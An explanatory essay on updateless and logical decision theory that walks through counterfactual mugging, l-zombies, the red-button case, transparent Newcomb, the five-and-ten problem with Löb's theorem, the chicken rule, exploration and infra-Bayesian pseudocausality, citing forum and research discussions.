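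Garrabrant replied that pi has a googolth (10^100th) digit whether or not anybody calculates it, and that a decision procedure likewise has an output even if nobody runs it. The objector answered that pi stays the same whether or not we calculate it, but a program that nobody has run has not produced any output.

They are talking about different things. The value of a function for a given input, like a digit of pi, is fixed whether or not anyone works it out. Saying or believing something is an event that requires someone to do it. Asking for the value is ordinary, and one commenter noted that statisticians have spent almost a century estimating how a plot of land would have done with fertiliser that nobody put on it.

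Omega needs only the value, and it can often get this with little computation. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can predict that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000, without running it or reading its code. With harder programs, predicting the output can become difficult to distinguish from running the program. A commenter imagined Bob, who denies having installed anything that runs JavaScript programs. He says his software only works out what each program would have output if it had run, and displays that. If Omega predicts you as thoroughly as Bob's software does, you are no longer an l-zombie on tails, and you have the ordinary reason to wonder whether you are inside the prediction. Nobody in the discussion found a sharp line between predicting a program's output and running it.

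The objection defeats the version of Fallenstein's argument that relies on the worry "I might be an l-zombie", because nobody who has that worry is one. But the case for B doesn't depend on that worry. Even if you are certain that you are real, your choice is your procedure's output for "heads", and what Omega does on tails depends on that output. The argument still needs a reason to give weight to tails once you have heard "heads". L-zombies illustrate that your choice would have mattered on tails, but they don't show how much a world that never happened should count.

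### The red button

Another reason for Fallenstein's change of mind was that updating can give a plainly absurd answer. Suppose you wake up in the year 2100. Omega tells you that it kidnapped you and some friends in 2014, and hands you a box with a red button. If you press the button, Omega will torture you all to death. If you don't, you can live out a more or less normal life. Fallenstein later agreed that losing a dollar would have made the same point as torture.

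Omega also tells you that you have the button because either humanity is thriving and Omega predicted that you would press it, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, Omega would have woken you without the button. As with the $1 offer, whether you get to choose depends on what Omega expects you to choose.

Fallenstein calls the most direct way of updating in such cases *naive Bayesian decision theory*. For each policy π, the agent keeps only the worlds where someone with that policy would be in its present position, and scales up their probabilities so that they add to 1:

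P(ω | π) = P(ω) × m(ω, π) / Σ P(ω′) × m(ω′, π)

The sum runs over all worlds ω′. As in the pseudo-Bayesian theory, *m* is 1 if an observer in the agent's position exists in that world, and 0 otherwise. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest value of

Σ P(ω | π) × U(ω, π)

Suppose humanity was equally likely to thrive or die out, and Omega errs 1% of the time. Suppose also that you value humanity's survival at 1,000 and being tortured at −1. If you are someone who presses, you get the button when humanity is thriving and Omega is right (probability 0.495) or when humanity is extinct and Omega is wrong (0.005). So if you hold the button, humanity is thriving with probability 0.495/0.5 = 99%. If you are someone who doesn't press, the two probabilities swap, and holding the button means humanity is thriving with probability 1%.

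| Policy | Chance that humanity is thriving, if you hold the button | Value after updating | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 99% | 989 | 499.5 |
| Don't press | 1% | 10 | 500 |

The naive theory implies that you should press the button, because it treats getting yourself tortured as a way to save the world. Imagine 1,000 runs with someone who would press and 1,000 with someone who wouldn't. Humanity thrives in about 500 runs of each set. The presser gets the button in 495 of the good runs and 5 of the bad ones, and suffers in all 500 of those runs. The other person never suffers. Each percentage in the table is correct for the people it describes, but the percentages differ because of how Omega hands out buttons, not because pressing helps humanity.

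One reader thought that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should also press. Another replied that you should ask which policy you would commit to before the story began. Committing to one box gets you a million dollars, while committing to press gets you tortured half the time and doesn't change humanity's chances.

A third reader asked how the case differs from the *smoking lesion*, a standard problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. In that problem, smokers are more likely to get cancer in the population as a whole. Pressing the button is correlated with living in a thriving world only among people to whom Omega gave a button. An EDT agent therefore doesn't press the button if it fixes its policy before it wakes, and presses only if it updates first.

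Fallenstein considered a repair in which the agent drops a world only if no policy would put it in its present position there. In this story someone gets the button in every world, so the agent drops nothing and doesn't press. But the worlds it drops then depend on which options it considers, and Fallenstein rejected the repair as ad hoc. The pseudo-Bayesian theory also favours pressing. Fallenstein concluded that trying to update in such problems is hopeless in general, and that agents should choose without updating.

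The conclusion is too broad, because a CDT agent can update and still not press the button. Whatever probability *p* it gives to humanity thriving, it uses the same *p* for both acts, since pressing can't change humanity's fate. Pressing is then worth 1,000*p* − 1 and not pressing 1,000*p*. An agent reaches the absurd answer only if it updates on holding the button and also lets the probability of a thriving humanity vary with the act it is considering. EDT agents that update do both, and DiGiovanni defends this combination. He could say that such an agent should commit beforehand never to press, but an agent that first hears of the button on waking would, by these numbers, press it.

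### A million people and one coin

Much the same trouble arises when everyone exists whatever happens. *SUDT* includes a problem by the forum member Psy-Kosh, in which Omega puts you and 999,999 other people in separate rooms and tosses the coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks all of you to say H or T. If it lands tails, Omega asks only one person, chosen at random. Humanity survives if everyone Omega asks correctly says how the coin landed.

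Omega asks you. It was certain to ask you if the coin landed heads, but had only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so if it landed tails, so being asked moves the odds from 999 to 1 against heads to about 1,001 to 1 in favour. All of you reason alike, so if you say H, the others will too, and humanity seems to have a 99.9% chance of survival. But a group whose policy is to say H survives only when the coin lands heads, which is once in 1,000 tosses, compared with 999 times for a group whose policy is to say T.

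The belief that the coin landed heads is reasonable. In 1,000 typical tosses, the coin lands heads once, and Omega asks a million people. On each of the other 999 tosses, Omega asks one person. If everyone asked believes that the coin landed heads, a million are right and 999 are wrong, but the whole world depends on each of those 999.

A commenter on a version with copies of a single person suggested that updating needn't lead to H, because on heads you are responsible for only a small part of the decision. The commenter put your share at a thousandth, which reduces the odds from 1,001 to 1 to 1.001 to 1, still slightly in favour of H. With a million copies, the share should be a millionth, which makes the odds 999 to 1 in favour of T, the same as ex ante.

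In this case, an agent can update and still choose well if it divides responsibility correctly. This works because being asked makes tails very unlikely but still possible. In counterfactual mugging, the agent learns how the coin landed, so the other outcome now has probability zero, and dividing responsibility can't restore any weight to it.

### Believing one thing and choosing by another

Fallenstein proposes updating when forming beliefs but not when making choices. If Omega tells you that the coin landed heads, you should believe it, but still choose B and feel deeply sad, because humanity is about to die. Feeling pleased that you chose the policy that gives humanity a 99.9% chance of surviving would be misplaced, because the only version of you who actually felt pleased would be the one in the doomed world. In the other world, the pleased version of you is an l-zombie.

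One commenter disagreed, saying that anyone who has made a good moral choice and saved humanity should be happy about it. That applies to someone who learns that humanity survived, but Fallenstein's chooser has just learned the opposite.

Dai had not distinguished choice from feeling in a 2010 argument about the *Great Filter*, which is whatever stops dead matter from developing into civilisations that spread through space. If the filter lies ahead of us, we are probably doomed. Dai imagined that a million years ago Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press a certain button today, and tossed a coin. On tails, Omega did nothing. On heads, it destroyed the Earth right then unless it predicted that you would press the button, in which case it set the device to destroy the Earth just after you pressed.

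If you treat your existence as evidence, you should not press the button. You exist, so if you aren't going to press, the coin must have landed tails and the Earth is safe. If you are going to press, there is an even chance that you will destroy the Earth. Judged before the coin is tossed, though, pressing is better, because the Earth survives on tails under either policy, and on heads pressing gives it another million years.

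Dai argued that if you would choose a late filter over an early one, you should count evidence of a late filter as good news. Fallenstein came to agree about the choice, but not that the evidence is good news. You can prefer the policy that gives the Earth those extra years and still be sorry to learn that its end is near. Another critic similarly argued that what one might have wanted before the universe began has little to do with what is bad news for people now.

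The split makes sense because we judge beliefs by whether the people who hold them are right, so only worlds where someone holds them count. Choices matter for their effects, and a choice can affect even a world where nobody makes it, if someone there acts on a prediction of it. So a rule that is excellent for forming beliefs can still lead to disastrous choices.

It also conflicts with the usual view that your degree of belief in something is the odds at which you would bet on it. Fallenstein's agent is certain that the coin landed heads, yet it chooses as if tails were 999 times as likely. A commenter on *SUDT* asked why Fallenstein thought questions of belief were meaningful at all. Fallenstein's answer, given elsewhere, was that a person may want to know what the physical world is like even if this makes no difference to what they should do. That is coherent if beliefs aim at accuracy,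 but someone who defines belief by betting will deny that the agent believes the coin landed heads.

Your existence can be evidence for your beliefs, though some people deny even this because you could never observe your own non-existence. For example, a patient who wakes up after a dangerous operation has some evidence that the surgeon was good, even though the patient would not have noticed a failure. *Your existence is informative* adds that redefining yourself can't get rid of the evidence. If you define yourself as something that exists in every possible world, as people do when they identify with their decision procedure, you no longer know whether you are "yourself", and finding out tells you as much as finding out that you exist did before. So although Fallenstein is right that the mathematical process exists however the coin lands, the person who heard the result still has evidence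 about how it landed.

Turning that evidence into exact probabilities is harder. According to *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, every rule for doing so leads to a paradox. Under Thirding, you can know in advance which way your probability for something will move, as with Sleeping Beauty's probability for heads, which falls when she wakes. Under the rival *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all actual observers, and your choices can then change the probability of past events. The post concludes that anthropic probability is not a coherent concept. If so, that is a reason to keep it out of choices, but it also leaves fewer coherent anthropic beliefs for Fallenstein to hold.

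### What the views have to answer

| Agent | The $1 offer | The 1 in 1,000 coin, after heads | The red button |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent that updates | Takes it | A | Leaves it alone |
| EDT agent that updates | Takes it | A | Presses it |
| Updateless agent | Tie, if it doesn't mind whether it is there | B | Leaves it alone |

Those who limit stability to future predictions have to explain why an old prediction should not matter when it would have saved or doomed just as many people as a new one. Those who rely on being unsure whether they are real have no reply to the l-zombie case, in which Omega runs nobody. Those who would act on knowing that they are real can avoid the red button if they follow causal decision theory, but they have a problem if they follow evidential decision theory. Those who hold the updateless view have to justify destroying humanity based on a probability they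 no longer believe.

People who think the answer depends on an agent's values can point to agents that choose A because they don't care about worlds where they don't exist. Discussing *SUDT*, Fallenstein tried to imagine being an l-zombie who could influence the real world, and reported still caring what happened there. This is evidence about Fallenstein's values, and perhaps most people's, but an agent with narrower concerns could answer differently without being mistaken.

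You can be certain that you are real in every one of these cases, so better evidence of it won't settle the disagreement. Proving that rational agents must use the same probabilities for choosing as for believing would rule out Fallenstein's split. Proving that they must count a choice's effects in every world it influences would make their existence irrelevant to their choices, however much they can learn from it. Nobody has proved either claim without assuming something the other side rejects. In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai suggests that updating on one's existence might be correct only for agents with *indexical* values, which are values about "me" or "now", and that humans may be among the few agents who have them. He leaves open whether we ought to have them.

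The red button case shows that even agreeing about the evidence would not be enough. A CDT agent and an EDT agent can hold the same box, remember the same prior and update on the same facts, but will still disagree about what would be different if they pressed the button.

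## What "if I chose otherwise" means for such an agent

It is even harder to say what a choice would change when that choice would have prevented the situation you are in. In *transparent Newcomb*, you can see into both boxes. Omega puts a million in the large box if it predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. Suppose you look and see the million.

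If Omega never errs, nobody who would take both boxes ever sees a full box, even though taking both when the box is full seems to get you $1,001,000. What should a decision procedure return on the input "the box is full", if returning "take both" means that the box is never full?

If Omega errs 1% of the time, every case occurs and we can compare them. Suppose everyone takes both boxes when the large one is empty.

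| What you do on seeing a full box | How often it is full | What you get when it is full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only that box | 99% | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | 1% | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Abram Demski explains why academic and updateless theorists judge this case differently. Academic theorists tend to ask how good a theory's advice is for an agent already in the situation, so they compare the payoffs when the box is full and ignore how the decision affects who sees a full box. Updateless theorists include that effect and compare average payoffs. Schwarz takes the academic side and notes that you do better by following CDT whether the box you see is full or empty.

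If Omega never errs, nobody collects the $1,001,000. An agent that sees the million and trusts Omega can deduce that it will take one box. Demski argues that it still makes sense to ask what would follow if it took both, because a CDT agent does have a response to seeing a full box, which is to take both, and that response is why it never sees the million. His motto is that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent.

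In his own example, Omega cooks you a dinner chosen from the meals it predicts you will eat. If something you hate arrives, you can deduce that you are going to eat it. You should still be someone who would refuse it, because then it never arrives. The story also has to specify what Omega does if you would refuse everything. The $1 offer has the same structure, except that only people who would refuse the offer receive it.

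Another forum member objected that you can't literally make your own situation inconsistent, since any situation you are in is consistent. But you can write a program whose output for a certain input guarantees that it never encounters the situation the input describes. Demski agreed with most of this but didn't want to rely on inputs, because an agent sometimes learns what it will do by reasoning about its own code, without any outside input.

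### An agent that knows its own code

Suppose a deterministic program runs in a deterministic world and has complete descriptions of itself and that world. It will take exactly one action. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask what "would happen" if it took another. The program has to answer this question to choose, even though the question looks ill-defined.

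An EDT agent evaluates the other action by the probability of each outcome conditional on it. If the agent's description of itself is accurate enough, that action has probability zero, and conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. Adding a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result can be absurd. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the best action, it has a damaged processor and would pay a good deal for a reset, so it judges the best action to be bad.

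A CDT agent imagines that something outside it sets its action, while everything the action doesn't cause stays the same. This gives a definite answer once the agent has a causal diagram with its action as a single node. Such a diagram is hard to draw for an agent made of transistors, especially if thinking harder about one of the actions would overheat them. The answer also ignores the link between the agent and its copies. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, the CDT agent considers cases where one cooperates and the other defects, which identical programs can't do.

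Updateless agents preserve that link by supposing that the procedure returns something other than what it does. Such a supposition is a *logical counterfactual*, and Dai left evaluating it to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" in his theory. Some of these suppositions seem easy. Most computer scientists believe that certain problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, and internet security depends on those problems being hard. We can describe how that security would fail if they were wrong, and we could still do so after someone proved them right. In formal logic, though, everything follows from a logically false supposition, so logic gives no basis for preferring one consequence to another.

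### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by formal logic can therefore go wrong on a trivial choice. A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and an agent A may take one. It knows its own code and how the world works. For each bill, it searches for a proof in *Peano arithmetic*, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers, of a statement of the form "if A takes this bill, it gets so many dollars". Then it takes the bill with the higher figure. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out how this agent can end up with $5:

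1. Arithmetic proves "if A takes the $5, it gets $5", and A finds this proof.
2. Suppose there is a proof that A takes the $5.
3. A can take only one bill, so there is also a proof that A doesn't take the $10.
4. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So there is a proof of "if A takes the $10, it gets $0".
5. Suppose A looks for that proof before it looks for one that the $10 is worth $10. It then compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
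6. So if there is a proof that A takes the $5, then A takes the $5. Arithmetic can prove this too, since it follows from A's code.
7. By Löb's theorem, whenever arithmetic proves "if there is a proof of S, then S", it also proves S. So there is a proof that A takes the $5, and A takes it.

Everything the agent has proved is true. "If A takes the $10, it gets $0" is true in the logical sense because A doesn't take the $10. Benson-Tilsen calls such a statement a *spurious counterfactual*, since its truth doesn't depend on how much an agent would get by taking the $10.

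The fifth step works only if A knows something about the order of its own search. If it worked for any agent, the same argument would also prove that A takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. For agents that do know the order, Benson-Tilsen proves that the true payoffs and the first payoff they check for each action determine their choice. Here, leaving ties aside, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first figure it tries for the $10 bill is below both $5 and the first figure it tries for the $5 bill. For example, an agent that first tries $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill takes the $5.

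People easily choose $10 over $5, and a reader of *Decision Theory* (2018), by Demski and Garrabrant, asked what they do that a program can't. Demski answered in the comments that if you know you will take the $10, you can easily say what would happen if you took the $5, as long as you think only about the money. If you also think about yourself, you may have to imagine that you had gone blind, because you wouldn't otherwise pick the smaller bill. This strange belief does no harm, since you take the $10 anyway. A program that reasons about itself as part of the world can hold an equally strange belief about the better option and never discover that the belief is false.

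### Doing what you have proved you won't do

Nesov proposed a repair now called the *chicken rule*. Before the agent looks for payoffs, it checks each action for a proof that it won't take that action. If it finds one, it takes the action immediately.

If arithmetic proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because it would respond by making the conclusion false. So no proof exists that it leaves the $10, the third step of the argument fails, and the agent goes on to find the real payoffs. The rule has its effect entirely through a situation that never occurs, like the threat of a beating in Alice's case.

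Benson-Tilsen shows that agents of this kind need something like the rule. Suppose an agent knows its search order and has an oracle that reveals whether any given statement has a proof, but otherwise knows only which actions and payoffs are possible. It can guarantee itself the best result only by starting every search with the highest possible payoff, or with infinity. A proof that it won't take some action would then make that action look unbeatable, and the agent would take it, or another that looked just as good for the same reason. That would contradict one of the proofs, so no such proof can exist. An agent that starts lower may do well in many worlds, but in others an action of middling value keeps it from taking the best one.

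Benson-Tilsen doesn't much like the rule, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. He leaves open whether an updateless agent would delete the rule from its code if it could. This matters for Nesov's claim, because an agent that would delete the rule isn't reflectively stable. Although the rule never fires, the agent may take the $5 without it. The tiling theorems don't help here, because they take the value of each policy as given.

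Soares and Fallenstein's version goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. It handles its own choices correctly, for much the same reason as the chicken rule. But when asked what would be best for a simple program that always picks the lowest of three prizes, it can answer with the middle prize. The program provably never picks that prize, so "if the program picks the middle prize, it gets the top payoff" is also provable.

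A commenter under *Decision Theory* thought the problem was mistaken. An agent that examines its code and sees that it takes the $10 needn't reason any further, because anything that took the $5 would be a different agent. Nesov replied that an agent usually doesn't know that its reasoning is actually happening, or even that its situation is logically possible. If it concludes that it takes the $5, it can take the $10 instead, which shows that the situation in which it reached that conclusion was impossible. So it must be able to reason inside situations that may turn out to be impossible. Nesov's remark about zombies rests on a similar idea, but this one also covers agents that couldn't have existed.

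### Exploring, and finding out that you are unreal

Another commenter under *Decision Theory*, who posts as Gurkenglas, suggested a different repair. The agent gives every action at least a tiny probability ε, so it never rules any action out. Suppose it finds a proof that the $10 is worth nothing. It would expect 5(1 − ε) = 5 − 5ε from taking the $5 almost always, but would get 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε. Finding the proof no longer makes its conclusion true, so Löb's theorem can't produce it.

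Garrabrant pointed out that this agent explores as well as being uncertain, since it sometimes takes the other action. It might therefore explore something irreversible, such as switching itself off. It could avoid this by simulating worlds where its random numbers came out differently and learning from the versions of itself that explore there. Gurkenglas meant something similar. His ε is smaller than any positive number, so exploration happens only in the agent's simulations of what would follow, never in reality.

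An agent that finds itself doing something it does with probability ε can therefore work out that it is in a counterfactual simulation. According to Gurkenglas, it should "of course carry on", to help the version of itself running the simulation.

Suppose the simulated agent doesn't carry on as if it were real. It picks up the $10, realises it is simulated, and drops the bill because simulated money is worthless. Taking the $10 therefore leaves the agent with nothing in the simulation, so the real agent takes the $5. An agent that foresaw this would edit itself to carry on. So here stability does require the agent to act the same whether or not it is real, even when it knows that it isn't.

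The argument is narrow, though, because the simulation causes the real agent's beliefs. A CDT agent would therefore make the edit too, without giving any weight to what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Like the simulation view, the argument also assumes that the simulated agent cares how the real one does.

Exploration has other problems. An agent that learns from simulated worlds has to assume that its environment doesn't learn from them too, because the environment might then reward the agent in one world for what it did in another. Garrabrant also thought that random numbers that affect only the agent's own action would in effect make it a CDT agent.

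He gave the agent a twin to show how the spurious proof could come back. The two have the same code, face the same two bills, and get nothing if they choose differently. Even if the agent ignores every proof about its own action, it might prove that its twin takes the $5. Taking the $10 then looks worthless, so both take the $5, which makes the proof correct. Gurkenglas answered that the twins explore separately, so neither can prove that they will match. If both mean to take the $10, each expects 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², which is close to $10 when ε is small. This answer works if the twins use separate random numbers. If every copy used the same ones, they would explore together, and the proof that they match would still hold.

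### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In counterfactual mugging, the coin could have landed heads. In 2009 Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi to see whether that possibility mattered. Omega tells you it has just calculated that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay on an even digit. To someone who doesn't know the digit, paying has an expected value of $4,950, as before. But once you have calculated the digit, the case in which it is odd and you win is a contradiction.

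Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could land either way while a mathematical fact couldn't. It is harder to explain how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose Omega uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and has to predict what you would do if 5 were even. If Omega runs your code and your code checks the digit, the check will return "odd". Nesov's Omega therefore edits the code to replace that result with "even". The table gives the value of three policies before anyone knows the digit.

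| Policy | Omega runs your code unaltered | Omega makes the digit come out even |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Check the digit and pay only if it is odd | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If Omega leaves your code alone, you should check the digit and act on what you find. If the digit is odd, the copy that Omega runs also finds that it is odd and says "pay", so you get $10,000. If it is even, you keep your $100. A stable agent has a reason to ignore its own arithmetic only if Omega alters its code.

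Surgery is harder to define for the digit than for the coin. The result of a coin toss is an input, so Omega can swap it for another. But you compute whether the digit is odd, perhaps in several places, and that computation may not appear anywhere as a separate piece of code. Nesov thought the meaning of Omega's question would determine what to change. A commenter asked what Omega would do if the number 0 were used in place of the digit, since it is hard to say how anyone would behave if 0 were odd.

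One reply in the discussion raises a serious problem for Nesov's claim. If what you "would do if the digit were even" depends on the details of Omega's code, then an agent that knew those details would edit itself so that Omega's surgery gave a profitable answer. A different Omega would call for a different edit. If a stable agent must have nothing to gain from editing itself, whichever Omega it faces, then no agent is stable, and Nesov's claim would be only vacuously true for this class of problems.

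The problem disappears if Omega predicts what you would do when *told* that the digit is even, because it can run your code on that message. But then you may doubt the message. A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* says that if you check the digit yourself, there is no fact about what you would have done after confirming something false. If you don't check, Omega can lie to you. One could ask what you would do if your check went wrong, but then you have to doubt your own mind. Dai proposed accepting that doubt. An agent whose code might have been altered can't tell whether the digit is even or its code has been altered, so it should act as if it didn't know whether the digit is even. This is the simulation view again, and it requires Omega to run the altered code.

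### Whether stability still requires paying

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* also gives the most direct argument that it does. An AI has to write a program P that will face the digit version of the mugging. The AI can't calculate the digit, but P will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether P pays if Omega asks. Making P pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi will accept, so it will write P to pay even when the digit is as obvious to P as 2 + 2 = 4.

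*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) concludes that a clever agent that refuses to pay is reflectively inconsistent "in some sense", because a weaker agent writing a clever one would write one that pays. The qualification matters because the weaker agent is in the same position as the CDT agent on the night before the toss. A clever agent that already knows the digit and cares only about the money it can still get sees no gain in changing itself into one that pays. The argument therefore covers only calculations the agent has yet to make, which is the same cut-off as before, except that it depends on what the agent has calculated rather than what it has observed.

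The same notes suggest that an agent should act on a *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it inherits from creators who couldn't calculate the answers. The agent would pay Omega, but if offered an ordinary bet on the digit, it would calculate the digit. This seems right for an agent whose creators wanted both results, but the agent must still work out which kind of deal it is facing.

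### The counterfactuals an agent would choose to have

Reflective stability might also help define logical counterfactuals. In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, Demski (2015) proposes that the right notion is the one that an agent without it would rewrite itself to have.

His example is Sandy, who bets with Omega on digits of pi so remote that neither can guess them better than chance. Omega can't force Sandy to pay, but it can predict her perfectly, and it bets only if it predicts that she will pay when she loses. If she wins $120 or loses $100, each bet is worth $10 to her on average. Sandy is updateless about what she observes, so she would pay if she lost a bet on a coin flip, but she updates on what she calculates. If Omega showed her a proof that she had lost, she would rule out the case in which she won, and paying would seem to lose her $100 for nothing.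 Omega foresees that she would refuse, so it never bets with her. If she can edit herself, she will stop letting calculations rule out the case in which she won.

Demski raises two objections himself. He hasn't specified how Sandy decides, so it isn't certain she would refuse. And Omega must already have some idea of what Sandy would do if she lost, so it may be forcing its own notion of a counterfactual on her. With a different Omega, she might adopt a different notion.

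Demski answers more generally that an agent with limited time can only estimate the value of its policies. If it changes the estimate as it calculates, its later choices will conflict with its earlier ones, so it will want to freeze the estimate. But it can't freeze all its mathematical beliefs, or it would never learn that a theorem is true. Demski therefore treats the result of each calculation like an observation. The agent chooses a policy in advance that specifies what to do after each possible result, including results that are in fact impossible, and later follows whichever part applies. Dai's agent learned from the urn in the same way.

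To give the impossible results a probability, the agent treats mathematics as if it were partly random. Before checking whether a set of statements is consistent, it assigns a 25% chance to finding a contradiction at the first step, 12.5% at the second, and so on, for a total of 50%. Demski admits that this is a very rough model and that he doesn't know what the agent should do when several policies tie for best.

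The general argument answers the first objection better than the second. It gives an agent a reason not to change its weights halfway through a calculation, but it doesn't determine what the weights should have been or how Omega should fill in an impossible case. Demski also says that the agent will freeze its current estimate. If the agent freezes it after calculating the 10,000th digit, the estimate already includes the 8, and the agent keeps its $100. His proposal therefore makes an agent consistent only from the time it freezes its estimate, which is less than Nesov's claim requires.

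### Choices in situations that never arise

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their world exactly. These agents have a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian has, and they choose the policy with the best worst case. The agent considers each prediction Omega might have made. If its policy would contradict a prediction, it treats that case as impossible and gives it the highest possible value, so the case never counts as the worst. This has a similar effect to the chicken rule.

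| Problem and policy | If Omega predicted one box | If Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box: take one | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | $1,000,000 |
| Opaque box: take both | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent box: take one if it is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent box: take both if it is full | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box in the ordinary problem but has no reason to in the transparent one. If Omega wrongly predicts that it would take both, the box is empty, and the agent never gets to show that the prediction was wrong. The missing condition is called *pseudocausality*. Roughly, what happens to an agent must not depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising under its policy. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega violates this condition, since an agent that would take both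 boxes gets an empty box because of a choice it never faces. If Omega sometimes fills the box by accident, every choice that matters has some chance of arising, and the condition holds.

Counterfactual mugging with a coin also satisfies pseudocausality, since Omega asks for money half the time whatever the agent's policy is. If Omega predicted payment, paying is worth $4,950, and if it predicted refusal, paying contradicts the prediction. The worst case for refusing is $0, so the agent pays. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of posts that sets out the theory, covers repeated versions of these problems. One of its theorems uses pseudocausality to connect doing well by the theory's standard with doing well in the original problem.

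This limits what we can expect of a stable agent. It may have to give weight to a situation that could have arisen but didn't, without having to give any to one that never could have. One developer of the theory leans towards thinking we shouldn't expect agents to succeed where pseudocausality fails. That is reasonable for an agent that has to learn how Omega treats it. It is less convincing for an agent that already knows Omega's rule, because such an agent can see from the rule alone that those who would leave the $1,000 get the million.

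### Supposing that you are a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why an FDT agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood, that FDT gives a different output from the one it gives. He suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" in the problem at hand. That may be false, but it isn't impossible, because some possible agents choose A, and they need not follow FDT.

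He has several worries about the impossible supposition. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to refute them, but they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the second box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities would stop making sense too, because it would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear whether FDT's answers to other problems would stay the same if its answer to one problem were different. If they wouldn't, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

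On Schwarz's suggestion, an agent facing the two bills asks how the kind of agent that takes the $10 would fare, and can answer that such an agent would get $10. Proofs about its own code don't prevent this, as long as the agent doesn't hold that code fixed. In the digit version of the mugging, it can think about agents who would pay on being told that the digit is even, without imagining that 5 is even.

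When an agent supposes that it chose otherwise, it is hard to decide what else to change. In a LessWrong discussion of a similar idea, where the agent supposes that it has different source code, a critic imagined an agent that has learned over a lifetime that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To consider going right, it has to imagine being a program that goes right despite that experience. Such programs might exist mostly in strange worlds where going right pays $100, in which case the agent would go right. The idea's defender answered that these worlds are still less strange than one where a program built to get the most money picks the smaller sum. That may be so, but an agent can still choose badly by relying on the less strange supposition. The agent with the cosmic rays made the same mistake when it inferred too much from the sort of agent it would have to be to choose otherwise.

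Schwarz's suggestion allows someone to give full weight to unreal situations without giving any to impossible ones, but it doesn't make a stable agent keep its $100.

### What nobody has worked out

Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that they knew of no formal method for evaluating logical counterfactuals fit for use in decision theory, and that it wasn't clear a satisfactory one existed. Such a method would have to specify which laws of logic a program breaks when it returns something it doesn't actually return, and what happens to other programs that are similar to it but not copies.

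Moving from proofs to probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could imitate the chicken rule by taking any action to which it gives probability zero, but in one leading framework this may only make the action's probability infinitely small. An agent could also avoid spurious proofs by not knowing everything that follows from its beliefs, which is true of every real agent. This approach requires a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, such as the one Demski sketches using random consistency checks.

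These problems affect Nesov's original coin less than they may seem to. An agent that hears "tails" can consider both answers to that input, and Omega can run or analyse the procedure on the same input without supposing anything impossible. The agent still needs a way to compare the answer it will give with the one it won't, but it would also need this to choose between two bills on a table.
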